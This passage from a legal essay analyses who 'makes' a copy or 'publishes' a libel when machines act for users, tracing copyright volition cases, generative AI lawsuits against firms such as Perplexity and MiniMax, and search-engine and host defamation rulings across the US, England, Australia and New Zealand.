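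The appeals court reversed. It reasoned that "the person who actually presses the button" on a home video recorder makes the recording, not the company that built or owns the machine, and it saw no reason to treat a remote machine differently. It agreed that Cablevision, by choosing the channels, was more closely involved in the copying than a copy shop would be, but it still held that the customer made the copy. Clarida points out that the judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case and left open whether an operator might contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else had made it.

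Cablevision won outright because nobody in its case had raised secondary liability, whereas Netcom still had to face a claim about what it did after the warning.

The Supreme Court considered a similar service in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo kept thousands of tiny antennas in a central facility. Its system stayed idle until a subscriber chose a broadcast programme. Its computers then tuned one antenna for that subscriber alone, made a separate copy and streamed it a few seconds behind the broadcast. Aereo hoped this design would make each transmission private and the subscriber's own act.

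The Court held, by six votes to three, that Aereo itself performed the programmes publicly. In two earlier cases the Court had decided that cable systems merely helped viewers to receive broadcasts, and in 1976 Congress rewrote the statute to cover those systems. The majority considered Aereo's service so similar to cable that the subscriber's click did not change the result. It added that the user's role in operating the equipment and choosing the content might well matter in other cases.

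Justice Scalia's dissent in Aereo is the fullest discussion of volitional conduct by any member of the Court. He contrasted a copy shop with a video-on-demand service. The customer starts the process in both, but the video service chooses the films in its catalogue, and that choice makes it a direct infringer if it has no licence for them. In his view, Aereo did not choose the content and was like a copy shop that also gives its customers a library card. He did not think Aereo should necessarily escape liability, and said that the broadcasters could still try to prove secondary liability. He objected that the majority had held Aereo liable for resembling a cable company, a test that later judges would struggle to apply to other services.

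Both opinions have a weakness. The majority did not explain how much resemblance is enough. The dissent depends on the claim that Aereo chose no content, although Aereo had built its service to deliver a particular set of broadcast channels. If selecting those channels was not a choice of content, it isn't clear why assembling a film catalogue is, except that a catalogue involves more choices.

### The test, and the objections to it

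Lower courts have mostly treated *Aereo* as a decision about services that resemble cable television and continued to require volitional conduct. Roughly, an operator infringes directly if its staff, or software acting without a user's instruction, selects the material to be copied or starts the copying, but not if it only runs a general system that copies what users choose when they tell it to. A federal appeals court stated the rule in much this way in a 2019 case about photographs on the property site Zillow.

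Whether a person saw the content does not settle whether the operator is liable. Webbworld was liable for pictures that a program had collected, while LoopNet was not liable for pictures that an employee had approved. Under American copyright law, therefore, automation does not excuse an operator, but owning the machine is not enough to make the operator liable.

Few people who write about the word "volition" like it. Clarida complains that *Netcom* introduced it without a definition and that judges have argued about it ever since. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), another Usenet case, an appeals court said that it means proximate cause, not willing or choosing. Proximate cause is the principle courts use to decide which of an injury's many causes should carry legal responsibility. Two senior judges of another appeals court then disagreed with each other about the term in *BWP v. Polyvore*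 (2019). Judge Newman thought that volition was just causation under a confusing name. Judge Walker, who had written the *Cartoon Network* opinion, insisted that it was a separate requirement and did not want to import the "baggage" of proximate cause, which he associated with negligence.

Clarida mainly criticizes a 2022 decision, *ABKCO v. Sagan*. William Sagan had bought unlicensed concert recordings and knew about the licensing problem. He picked the concerts to sell online and told his chief technology officer to digitize and post them. The appeals court held that Sagan was not personally a direct infringer because there was no evidence that he had pressed the button. A different appeals court had earlier ruled the other way, against an archbishop who told a priest to post infringing texts on his website. The Supreme Court declined to hear the *ABKCO* case.

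The result is hard to defend. *Cartoon Network* used the button to distinguish a customer from the company that owned the machine, but in *ABKCO* the same phrase protected a man from the consequences of his own instructions. Clarida argues that the mistake is to assume that only one person can be responsible for a copy, when ordinary injury law allows several people to be responsible for the same harm. He cites a New York case in which a passenger encouraged a driver to chase a drunk motorist, who died in a crash, and the passenger could be liable along with the driver.

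Replacing volition with proximate cause might change less than expected. Clarida himself thinks that someone who builds a general system will usually escape direct liability, because the user's independent decision comes between the system and the infringement. *Netcom* and *Cartoon Network* would probably come out the same way, and only cases like Sagan's would change. He also concedes that proximate cause is vague, and quotes a 1920s scholar who compared it to the joker in poker. An operator deciding whether to launch a service would learn little from such a test.

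Still, causation describes what the courts have been doing better than volition does. *LoopNet* makes no sense as a ruling on whether somebody at the company made a deliberate choice, since somebody did, but it makes some sense as a ruling on whether that choice was important enough, compared with the broker's, to make the company liable. That is a policy judgment, and a court that openly says so has to give reasons for it.

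Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is more favourable to the doctrine. He treats it as a form of proximate cause that developed in response to the rule in *MAI*. Courts needed some way to limit liability because, if every copy in a computer's memory counts and liability for copies is strict, almost anyone who runs a computer network infringes many times over.

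### Generative AI and the missing button

A generative AI system, which produces text, pictures or video in reply to a typed prompt, doesn't fit the earlier cases well. Erlich supplied the text that Netcom copied, and the brokers supplied LoopNet's photographs. Cablevision's customers supplied no material, but they chose the particular programmes to record. Someone who types a general question into an AI search engine has usually neither supplied the material nor chosen a particular work to copy, and the operator has gathered the material used to produce the answer.

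Perplexity, which runs such a search engine, has made the most direct attempt to use the doctrine, first in November 2025 against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that it repeated the argument the following February against two newspaper companies. Perplexity said that any infringing answers resulted from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity". It also described those queries as highly unusual behaviour by people preparing a lawsuit, and called that behaviour the proximate cause. It has since asked another judge to narrow a suit by CNN on similar grounds.

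Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, a law firm's commentary from March 2026, traces the argument to *Cartoon Network*. The argument is that a user enters a query, the system carries it out, and nobody at the company decides at that moment to copy an article. The firm wrote that no court had yet evaluated this theory for a generative AI search engine. In June 2026, the case page for *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* on Law360, a legal news service, still listed no ruling on the motion.

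Perplexity's argument is strongest when a user asks for the full text of a named article, because the user has chosen the work and asked for a copy, much as Cablevision's customer did. It is weaker when someone asks what happened in yesterday's election and gets three paragraphs of a newspaper's report. That user wanted an answer and let the system choose the source. The program is then acting more like Webbworld's, since it selects material that the copyright owner never sent to Perplexity.

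A ruling under a related law also suggests some difficulty for Perplexity. Reddit, the discussion site, accused it of getting round technical barriers to collect data, which is a separate wrong from copyright infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court allowed the claim to proceed against Perplexity as a direct actor because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the queries itself. The judge was not applying *Netcom*, but a court that reasoned the same way about copying would be unlikely to treat the user as the only one who acted.

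Courts have meanwhile let several direct infringement claims over AI outputs go forward. In November 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss a claim that summaries produced by the AI company Cohere took the place of publishers' articles. Judges in the same court allowed similar claims against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims*, Naraghi reads two of the New York decisions as a refusal to settle difficult questions of similarity and causation before there is evidence. The rulings establish that such claims are possible, but not that the operator made the copy.

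Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, the company behind the video generator Hailuo AI, in California. According to one of the defendants, the studios relied mainly on 52 videos that their own lawyers had generated. *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes that defendant's reply that a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright. The defendant is assuming that whoever types the prompt makes the copy. If the company makes it, the lawyers were only customers who documented the company's copying.

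The judge let both the direct and the secondary claims proceed in May 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that he thought the samples plausibly showed that the system readily produces infringing images when prompted, and that the company had used the studios' characters in its advertising. The studios also alleged that the videos often contained details and background that were not in the prompt. If they prove that, it will be hard to say that the user alone determined what the system copied. The law firm's summary doesn't mention volition, so it would be unwise to treat the decision as a ruling on that issue.

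Scholars have proposed ways for courts to decide the question. Pager would look for the volitional act earlier, when the company assembles a library of protected works for training and makes the resulting system available to users. That resembles Justice Scalia's point about the video-on-demand catalogue. But Cablevision also chose what its customers could copy, and the court did not think that was enough. Goranin proposes a jury instruction and considers whether a developer's precautions against infringing outputs should count. After *LoopNet*, a filter would be unlikely to count against the company that installed it.

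The largest of these disputes is closer to a decision. In early November 2026, the New York court was considering whether it could decide the combined cases against OpenAI without a trial, and outsiders had filed 52 briefs, according to Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. It is uncertain whether that decision will deal with volition.

The question of who made the copy became more important in March 2026, when the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability for internet providers. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the image generator Midjourney is already relying on that ruling. A copyright owner who cannot show that an AI company did the copying itself now has fewer ways to hold the company liable for copying by others.

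If Perplexity does not make the copy, as it argues, then the person who typed the question presumably does, and the National Law Review has warned that users could be liable on this reasoning. Many of them would not know that an answer contained someone else's text, but they could still be liable unless their copying was fair use.

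## Does a machine's operator "publish" a libel that no human has read?

Liability in defamation depends on publication, and under the traditional rule almost any part in conveying a libel counts. An operator therefore cannot escape liability, as Netcom did, simply by pointing out that someone else started the process. In 1728 a court convicted a printer's servant who had not started the process either, but he had clapped down the press himself. Common-law judges have disagreed about whether a company publishes words that its equipment carried, extracted or displayed without any employee taking part.

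### A recorded message on leased equipment

Bishop Leroy Anderson oversaw 65 congregations of the Church of God in Christ in western New York. In 1969 Donald Jackson urged listeners to his weekly Buffalo radio broadcast to call two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused the bishop of, among other things, fathering illegitimate children by women and girls in the church. Equipment that Jackson leased from the New York Telephone Company played the recording automatically whenever someone called.

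The company soon learned of this when Anderson went to its Buffalo office with a letter from the county's social services department, which had no record of him as the father of any such child. The person in charge dialled the number and listened, then sent him to the area manager, who also heard the message and said he would try to get Jackson to stop. Jackson continued and added new accusations.

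Anderson sued the company. The trial judge found that it had not published the messages, but an intermediate court ordered a new trial. In *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co* (1974), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, restored the judgment for the company and adopted the reasons Witmer had given in his dissent in the intermediate court. Witmer contrasted telegraph companies, whose clerks pass messages on, with telephone companies. He thought it made no difference that Jackson had used a recording instead of speaking in person. He likened the company to someone who leases out a typewriter or a loudspeaker system, and who is not liable for the customer's words even after hearing about them.

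Judge Gabrielli, concurring, wrote more generally that a publisher "must have had a direct hand in disseminating the material", whoever wrote it. Under an older rule, anyone who knowingly supplies the means of circulating a libel helps to publish it. Gabrielli wanted to confine that rule to businesses with an editorial or at least a participatory role, such as newspapers, broadcasters and telegraph companies. He wrote that nobody would sue IBM over a leased typewriter or Xerox over a leased photocopier, even if the firm had been warned, and that a telephone company had less control than either because it had to serve the public.

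The typewriter comparison is imperfect because a leased typewriter sits in the customer's office and IBM has nothing to do with the letters that leave it, while New York Telephone connected every caller to Jackson's recording. Still, the company had not chosen the message, altered it or brought it to anyone's attention. The company won *Anderson* even though its managers had listened to the libel. The court based its decision about publication on what the company did, so knowing about the libel could not make the company a publisher.

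Even if the company did publish the messages, Witmer would have given it a broad privilege, partly because it would otherwise have to act as a censor. He imagined a political party running a telephone campaign against an official, who then complains that the script is untrue. Without the privilege, the company would have to investigate, decide who was right and perhaps cut the party off in the middle of an election. The same worry applies to many online operators, although most of them, unlike a telephone company, may choose their customers.

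### England: no human input, no publication

England's High Court took up the telephone comparison in *Bunt v Tilley* (2006). John Bunt sued three men over things they had written online, mostly on Usenet, and also sued their internet providers, AOL, Tiscali and British Telecom. The providers had only carried the messages from the men's computers towards servers that other firms ran, and had not hosted any of them.

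Mr Justice Eady dismissed the claims against the companies without a trial. He held that responsibility for publishing words requires "knowing involvement in the process of publication of the relevant words", and that a merely passive, instrumental part is not enough. He accepted that a publisher need not have read the libel, since editors are liable for items they have never seen if they have taken on a general responsibility for what goes into the paper. But he also cited an 1899 decision that a man who lent someone a newspaper he had not read, expecting it back the next day, had not published the libel in it.

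Eady held that an access provider, as a passive medium, has not published anything and so needs no defence, unlike a newsvendor, who has published the paper and does need one.

He distinguished an earlier English case, *Godfrey v Demon Internet*, in which an internet company left a defamatory posting on its own Usenet server after a complaint. The judge in that case held that the company published the posting each time a subscriber opened it. Demon's storage was nearly as automatic as anything AOL did, but Demon had chosen to receive and keep the newsgroups and could have deleted the posting.

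The same judge heard a harder case three years later in the High Court of Justice, *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation* (2009). Metropolitan sold distance-learning courses, including one in computer game design called Train2Game. People had complained about it at length on the forum of an American technology website. Anyone who searched Google for "Train2Game" saw, among the top results, the words "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger", which was the title a user had given to the forum discussion. "Scheidegger" was part of the company's former name.

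Google did more than carry a message. Its programs had visited the forum, copied its contents into an index, selected the page as relevant to the search and displayed a piece of it, all without human intervention. Metropolitan sued over the extract, or snippet, that Google showed on its own results page, and did not claim that Google was responsible for the forum.

Eady held that Google had not published the extract. No employee took part in the search, and the user chose the search terms. Google could not have stopped the extract from appearing unless it had taken some step in advance. He concluded that Google had not authorised or caused the display "in any meaningful sense" and was only a facilitator. His reasoning is close to that in *Cartoon Network*, which held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy.

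Eady then compared Google with the compiler of a library catalogue. Compilers are not responsible for a book's contents just because they list it. But a compiler who quotes a passage alleging that a living politician is corrupt could be liable for repeating the allegation, and Metropolitan could argue that Google had done the same. Eady answered that a human compiler will at some point have consciously chosen the wording, whereas web-crawling "robots" had done everything in Google's case.

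Eady clearly rejected the substitution argument. Under his ruling, someone who compiles a catalogue by hand can be liable for an entry, while the operator of a search engine is not liable for an extract that uses the same words and does the same harm. He reasoned that publication requires a mental element and that no human mind had been involved in producing this extract. But the people who wrote the program knew that it would show users pieces of other people's pages. Whether that counts as knowing involvement depends on whether the question is about extracts in general or this particular extract, and Eady assumed the narrower question without arguing for it.

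Eady may have had a practical reason to reject the claim on the question of publication. Parliament had largely replaced the common-law defence in 1996 with a statutory one, which is not open to commercial publishers and requires reasonable care. Eady doubted that Google could have used it, and he had trouble seeing how anyone could show reasonable care over a publication that involved no human input. If Google was a publisher, it might therefore have had no defence, even for extracts that nobody had complained about. He also found that Google was not a publisher in the period after Metropolitan's complaint, when Google was blocking the specific web addresses it had been given.

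Both decisions came from one judge at a preliminary stage, so no English court heard full evidence in either case about how the systems worked.

### Australia: the program did what its owner built it to do

Google relied on these rulings in Melbourne in 2012 and lost. A search for Michael Trkulja's name had produced a page of photographs that mixed his picture with those of men who had committed or been accused of serious crimes. The pictures carried his name and the caption "melbournecrime". A jury decided that the results falsely suggested he was so deeply involved in crime that his rivals had hired someone to kill him, and awarded him A$200,000. Google asked the judge to override the verdict, arguing that it had published nothing.

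Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, quotes much of the judge's answer. Trkulja's lawyers accepted that they had to prove an intention to publish. They argued that Google intended to publish everything its systems produced, because the programs were "doing exactly what Google Inc and its employees intended and required". The judge held that the jury could accept this. He compared Google to a newsagent, who intends to sell a newspaper without wishing to spread the libel in it. He also thought Eady's rule about passive roles would undermine the older cases, in which courts treated newsagents and libraries as publishers with a possible excuse, even though they are fairly passive too.

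No website had ever shown those photographs together under Trkulja's name. Google's software had assembled the page, which the judge called "a cut and paste creation". If Google had not published it, nobody had, and Trkulja would have had no original publisher to sue. In *Designtechnica*, by contrast, a forum user had written the offending phrase and the forum had displayed it first.

Google was a publisher, but the jury found it liable only for the photographs, and only after October 2009. The jury accepted the defence of innocent dissemination for the photographs until then and for all of the ordinary web results.

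Sookman defends the decision on the general principle that a person who automates a task is responsible for what the tool does in carrying it out. He cites a 2011 Canadian ruling that a property website agreed to a competitor's terms of use when it sent a program to copy the competitor's pages, because it knew what the terms were. He also notes that an Australian court had recently held the company behind a remote recording service very like Cablevision's jointly responsible with its customers for the copies. So courts also disagree outside libel law about who acts when a machine responds to a user.

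Janice Duffy's case in South Australia tested the same reasoning on text. Duffy had complained on the website Ripoff Report about some online psychics she had consulted. Other posts there then accused her of stalking and harassing psychics, among other things. A Google search for her name displayed extracts from those posts with links to them, and Google declined her request to remove them. The trial judge awarded her A$100,000 in 2015, and the state's appeal court upheld the award in 2017.

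*Case Law, Australia* (Tomlinson, 2017) summarises the appeal, in which Google argued that it could not have intended to publish any particular extract because there were more than 60 trillion changing web pages and over 100 billion searches a month. Chief Justice Kourakis replied that Google "intended its search engine to do what it programmed it to do", and that nobody had to prove it knew the content of the results. He thought the phrase "passive medium" misleading, because people program electronic media in advance to serve a purpose. He considered Google a publisher of the extracts because it "designs the programme which authors the words" and its conduct was the substantial cause of their appearing on the screen. Eady had found that the same process did not make Google a cause of publication in any meaningful sense.

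Kourakis nevertheless classed Google as a secondary publisher, like a bookseller. Google had no practical means of reviewing results before people saw them, so the court would not treat it as knowing their contents until it received notice.

The court also held Google liable for the linked Ripoff Report pages, reasoning that it had substantially and directly helped people to read them. Skinner (2015), in *Case Law, Australia*, had called the trial judge's ruling on that point perhaps the more controversial part of the case. If displaying a link counts as publishing the page behind it, a search engine publishes a large part of the web. Duffy later won a second case over search results, discussed in Clayton Utz's *Defamatory Google search results make it liable once again*.

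### Comments under a news story

The High Court's decision in *Voller* concerned comments on Facebook posts. Three media companies had posted links on their public Facebook pages to stories about Dylan Voller, who had been held in a youth detention centre in the Northern Territory. He sued the companies over users' comments that he said defamed him.

Facebook's software accepted the comments and displayed them at once. The companies could not switch commenting off, but they could use a filter to hide most comments and then release the ones they approved, if they employed enough people. They could also delete a comment later, but readers might already have seen it. The trial judge found that some of the stories could be expected to attract hostile remarks about their subjects. The companies also gained from active discussion, since comments raised a page's profile, which brought more readers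 and advertising revenue.

The companies argued that a publisher must intend to communicate the particular words complained of. They said they had merely run a page on which other people wrote, and in the lower courts they had compared themselves to a firm that supplies paper to a newspaper. Five of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected the argument. Three of them wrote that, to publish defamatory matter, "all that is required is a voluntary act of participation in its communication". The companies had published the comments because they had encouraged and helped people to post them. Gageler and Gordon explained that the defendant need only intend to provide a platform for the communication and need not know what the communication contains.

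This rules out the idea that an operator publishes only what its staff have read. But the court was answering only a preliminary question about publication, so it did not decide whether the companies could plead innocent dissemination. Nobody had asked it whether Facebook, which ran the software, was also a publisher. If a newspaper that uses the machine is a publisher, it is hard to see why the firm that owns the machine would not be. The judges spoke well of a Hong Kong decision which held, for much the same reasons, that the hosts of a discussion forum were publishers of its posts from the start.

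The test is too broad, because a telephone company also takes part voluntarily in carrying its customers' calls. Gageler and Gordon kept the old exception for telephones, reasoning that the caller speaks directly to the listener, but Facebook commenters also address readers directly over someone else's equipment. The better distinction is probably that the media companies chose the subject, invited the public to discuss it and put the replies under their own name, whereas New York Telephone had not suggested that Jackson talk about the bishop.

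### A link to someone else's page

A year later, the High Court of Australia found a limit in *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022). George Defteros was a Melbourne solicitor who had acted for well-known figures in the city's gangland wars. In 2004 he was charged with conspiring to murder a gangland figure, and the next day *The Age* ran an article headed "Underworld loses valued friend at court". The Director of Public Prosecutions withdrew the charges in 2005, but the article was still on the newspaper's website in 2016. A search for his name returned the headline as a link, with an extract that described Defteros only as a pub bouncer turned criminal lawyer who had always prided himself on avoiding a king hit.

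The complaint was that Google had published the article behind the link, not that the extract itself was defamatory. The trial judge agreed. She accepted that the search engine ran automatically and could not evaluate what a page meant, but according to CommBar Matters' *Defteros v Google LLC* she rejected Google's claim that it was a "passive tool", because Google's staff had designed it to work as it did. She compared it to a librarian who fetches a book and hands it over bookmarked at the right page, and awarded A$40,000. The state appeal court upheld her decision, reasoning that the search result enticed people to click.

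Mallesons' *Only the link* records that the High Court reversed by five votes to two. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson accepted that the publication rule is very broad, but they thought it required some connection between the defendant's conduct and the communication of the libel. The defendants in *Voller* had encouraged the comments and supplied the place for them. Google had no part in writing the article or putting it on the newspaper's site. It told searchers the article existed and gave them a quick way to reach it. The judges compared this to giving someone directions to a shop that sells a magazine, or even walking there with them, which nobody would call publishing the magazine.

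The majority in *Defteros* relied heavily on *Crookes v Newton*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that a link is a kind of reference and that posting one does not by itself publish the page it leads to. The links in *Crookes* were on a website run by one man, who could presumably have read every page before linking to it. The majority did not think that Google's case was stronger because its search engine was automated, or weaker because Google made money from searches. They also rejected the argument that a complaint could make Google a publisher, since notice is relevant to the defence of innocent dissemination and not to the act of publication.

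Justice Gageler agreed but admitted that the Canadian view was "by no means incontestable", because a link takes readers to the page as well as telling them about it. He wanted Australian and Canadian law to match on a matter so basic to the internet. He also left room for liability where something besides the link draws the reader in. In an 1894 English case, the court treated a man who had sat pointing at a defamatory placard as its publisher. Gageler thought *Duffy* was a similar case, because the extracts about her made people want to read more, but he would not extend it to search results generally.

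Justice Keane, dissenting, used the argument that had won in *Trkulja* and *Duffy*. In his view, Google participated in publication because it had designed its search engine to bring people almost instantly to pages they might want, and the engine worked as Google intended. Commentators at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) stressed how limited the majority's conclusions were and how much the five separate judgments differed.

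### Whether the cases conflict

The disagreement looks smaller once the cases are arranged by what the machine did.

| Case | What the machine did | Who supplied the words | Did the defendant publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anderson* | Played a customer's recording to callers | The customer | No, even after managers had heard it |
| *Bunt* | Connected users to the internet | The users | No |
| *Designtechnica* | Displayed a defamatory extract from a forum | A forum user | No |
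| *Trkulja* (2012) | Put photographs, a name and a caption together on a new page | Other websites, though none had combined them | Yes, with a defence for the early period |
| *Duffy* | Displayed defamatory extracts with links | People who posted on Ripoff Report | Yes, with a defence until notice |
| *Voller* | Displayed comments under the companies' own posts | Facebook users | Yes, with defences undecided |
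| *Defteros* | Displayed a harmless extract with a link | *The Age* | No |

One legal system could consistently reach most of these results. *Anderson* and *Bunt* concern carriers, and Australian judges cite the telephone rule with approval, although the judge in *Trkulja* doubted that internet companies are ever as passive as Eady supposed. Eady might well have decided *Voller* the same way, because a newspaper that opens a discussion under its own story has arguably taken on the general responsibility he described. *Defteros* reaches the same answer as *Designtechnica*, but about a link rather than defamatory words on Google's own page.

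*Designtechnica* and *Duffy* conflict. In both, Google's software took defamatory sentences from a third party's website and showed them to people who had searched for the claimant. For the period before anyone had complained, the London court held that Google was not a publisher, while the Adelaide court held that it was a publisher with an excuse. Google was blocking addresses for Metropolitan and had refused to help Duffy, which might explain different outcomes after a complaint but cannot explain different outcomes before one.

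In that early period the conflict has little effect on who pays, since Google would normally avoid liability under either approach. It matters more for the burden of proof, which falls on the operator once it needs a defence, and for what happens when the operator ignores a complaint.

Neither court's main reason is sufficient by itself. If the absence of human input prevented publication, a newspaper produced entirely by machine would have no publisher. The *Trkulja* page was a small example of this. But the Australian reply, that the program did what its owner intended, is true of nearly every working machine. New York Telephone's equipment played Jackson's message exactly as the company intended, and IBM's typewriters print whatever the typist types. The Australian reply also stretches the word "intended". The trial judge in *Defteros* found that 15% of Google searches had never been made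 before, so no employee could have foreseen what those results would contain.

A better way to separate the cases is by how much the machine contributed to what the reader saw. A telephone line adds nothing, and a link adds a pointer. The program that showed the "SCAM" heading selected the words and displayed them on Google's own page, and the one in *Trkulja* produced a meaning that had not existed before. The High Court took a similar view in 2018, when it allowed a later claim by Trkulja to continue. It held that deciding the question of publication required evidence about the nature and extent of Google's involvement in compiling its results. On that view, *Duffy* is right about extracts and *Designtechnica* is wrong, and Eady's example of the quoting librarian supports *Duffy*.

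Even *Duffy* only partly supports the substitution argument. The court held that automation did not stop Google from publishing, but it still left Google better off than an employer of human writers. If Google had employed people to choose and write up the extracts, it would have been a primary publisher, strictly liable and without the defence of innocent dissemination. Because a program did the work, the court let Google use that defence, as a bookseller could, on the ground that Google could not review the results in advance. The Canberra television station in *Thompson* had no chance to review its live interview either, but it could not use the defence.

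## What counts as knowledge when nobody reads the content

The defence that Google could use in *Duffy* ends once a distributor knows or should know of the libel. Newsvendors learn of a libel by reading the paper or hearing about it. An operator's staff read very little of what its system carries, so courts have had to decide what else counts as knowledge. They have also disagreed about whether knowing what an item says is enough.

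### A database treated as a newsstand

Around 1990, subscribers to CompuServe, an American online service, could reach thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. One of these, the Journalism Forum, carried a daily newsletter called *Rumorville*. CompuServe had hired a separate firm, Cameron Communications, to run the forum, and Cameron had a contract with the newsletter's publisher. The publisher loaded each issue straight into CompuServe's computers, where approved subscribers could read it immediately.

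Cubby was developing *Skuttlebut*, a rival to *Rumorville*, and sued after *Rumorville* described it as a "new start-up scam". In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), in the federal district court for the Southern District of New York, CompuServe accepted for the sake of argument that this and other remarks were defamatory. It argued that it was only a distributor and neither knew nor had reason to know of the remarks.

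The judge agreed and dismissed the claims against CompuServe without a trial. Samson's summary, *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc*, quotes him calling a computer database "the functional equivalent of a more traditional news vendor". He thought CompuServe could no more feasibly examine every publication it carried than a library or a bookshop could, and that a stricter rule for electronic distributors would burden the free flow of information.

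Here the substitution argument works in the operator's favour. The machine had replaced a newsvendor, so its operator kept a newsvendor's liability. The comparison suited *Rumorville*, a finished publication whose own publisher was also a defendant, but it fits less well for an anonymous post that no publisher has prepared.

Cameron's contract required it to review, edit and delete the forum's contents under CompuServe's standards. Cubby argued that CompuServe should be liable for Cameron's conduct. FindLaw reports that the court found CompuServe had too little control over Cameron for such liability, although CompuServe had also trained Cameron and promised to cover its losses. An operator could therefore hire another firm to review content without being treated as knowing what that firm might have read.

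The court had little need to explain what would have given CompuServe reason to know. The company said it had received no complaints about *Rumorville* before the lawsuit, and Cubby had no evidence that CompuServe knew.

### What a complaint does

In *Godfrey v Demon Internet* (1999), the operator had received a complaint. In January 1997 an unknown person posted an obscene message to a Usenet group about Thai culture, forged to look as though it came from Laurence Godfrey, a lecturer in England. Godfrey faxed Demon to say the message was forged and ask for its removal. Demon left it on its server until it expired about ten days later, and Godfrey sued only over the period after his fax.

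Demon relied on a defence Parliament created in 1996. It had to show that it took reasonable care and that it did not know, or have reason to believe, that it was contributing to the publication of a defamatory statement. Mr Justice Morland held that Demon could show neither after the fax, and he struck out the defence before trial.

The word "defamatory" makes this rule stricter than it looks, because in English law a statement is defamatory if it damages someone's reputation, whether or not it is true. An operator that receives a complaint about the plumber ad can therefore lose the defence without knowing whether he steals. It could still defend the case by proving that he does, but it is badly placed to collect the evidence. By contrast, *Netcom* protected an operator that could not reasonably check a copyright owner's claim.

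In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal treated complaints differently. Payam Tamiz objected to anonymous comments about him on *London Muslim*, a blog hosted by Google's Blogger service. Google took more than a month to forward his formal complaint to the blogger, who then removed the comments within days. Mr Justice Eady, who also decided *Designtechnica*, had compared Google to the owner of a wall covered with graffiti overnight. He reasoned that the owner does not become a publisher of the graffiti merely because he hasn't yet painted over it.

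The appeal judges preferred to compare Google to the golf club in *Byrne v Deane*, because it had provided something like a noticeboard, set the rules for using it and could remove comments. They agreed that Google had not published the comments before the complaint. But if it left them up for longer than it reasonably needed to respond, a court might infer that it had associated itself with them. Tamiz still lost, because few people were likely to have read old comments during the short period for which Google might have been liable, and the judges did not think the claim worth a trial.

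Demon was a publisher from the start, and the fax took away its defence, whereas the complaint to Google could have made Google a publisher for the first time. The High Court of Australia later refused, in *Defteros*, to give a complaint that effect. The *Tamiz* approach is better for operators before anyone complains, because they need no defence. After a complaint, it depends on inferring that the operator has adopted the comment as its own, which is often a fiction. A company that ignores a complaint about one comment among millions probably has too few people handling complaints.

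### Knowing, and having had reason to know

A host can also learn of a libel without a complaint, by reading his own page. In 2011 Christopher Murray set up a Facebook page calling for a boycott of a book by the New Zealand journalist Ian Wishart about a woman whose baby twins had been killed. The page drew some 250,000 comments. Wishart sued Murray over Murray's own remarks and other people's comments on the page.

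The New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Murray v Wishart* (2014) sets out Murray's evidence about the Facebook page he ran. Facebook did not let him check comments before they appeared, but he could delete them and block commenters. He read the page regularly, asked visitors to report abuse, acted on about ten reports and banned 50 users. New comments arrived so fast and refreshed the screen so often that he found it hard to go back through the old ones. He had also blocked Wishart and his supporters, which made it harder for Wishart to find out what people were saying and complain about it.

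The trial judge, Justice Courtney, held that a host in Murray's position publishes other people's comments in two situations. The first is when he knows of a defamatory comment and fails to remove it within a reasonable time, in circumstances suggesting that he takes responsibility for it. The second is when he does not know of the comment but ought to know that people are posting comments likely to be defamatory. She drew the "ought to know" test from *Emmens*.

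The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected that test and kept only actual knowledge. Its main objection was that once a defamatory comment exists, a host who ought to know of it "cannot do anything to avoid being treated as its publisher" (quoted in Stanford CIS (2014), a guide to the liability of internet companies from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society). The judges also found it odd that a host who had read the comment would have a reasonable time to delete it, while one who had merely been careless would be liable at once.

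Both objections are to the way Justice Courtney framed the test, and a court could meet them by giving the careless host a reasonable time too, counted from when he should have found the comment. The library in *Mudie's* was liable for missing public notices, and nobody called that strict liability. According to Stanford CIS, New Zealand's statutory defence for distributors also requires that the defendant's ignorance not result from his own negligence. After *Murray*, though, a host who doesn't know of a comment has not published it, so he needs no defence and a court never considers whether he was negligent.

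Deciding what a host knew is also difficult. The Court of Appeal told Wishart to rewrite his claim and, as Romanos (2016) reports, to identify the comments that Murray could be inferred to have known about. Murray's regular visits to the page are evidence that he had seen at least some of them. If he had never looked at the page, Wishart would have had no basis for that inference. Price (2014), in *Case Law, New Zealand*, describes the ruling as a restriction on hosts' liability. Hosts who seldom look at their pages benefit most from that restriction.

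### When an employee has looked

American copyright law has more detailed rules about knowledge. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) created "safe harbours", which protect online companies that meet certain conditions. To qualify, a company that stores material at a user's direction must not actually know that the material infringes, or be aware of facts that would make infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. If it learns of an infringement or receives a proper notice, it must remove the material promptly, but it does not have to search for infringing material.

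In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), the difficulty was deciding whose knowledge counted. LiveJournal, a blogging company, hosted a popular celebrity gossip community. A team of moderators, mostly volunteers but led by a paid employee, read users' submissions and published about a third of them. Mavrix, a photo agency, sued over 20 of its pictures without complaining to LiveJournal first. Some of the pictures carried Mavrix's watermark.

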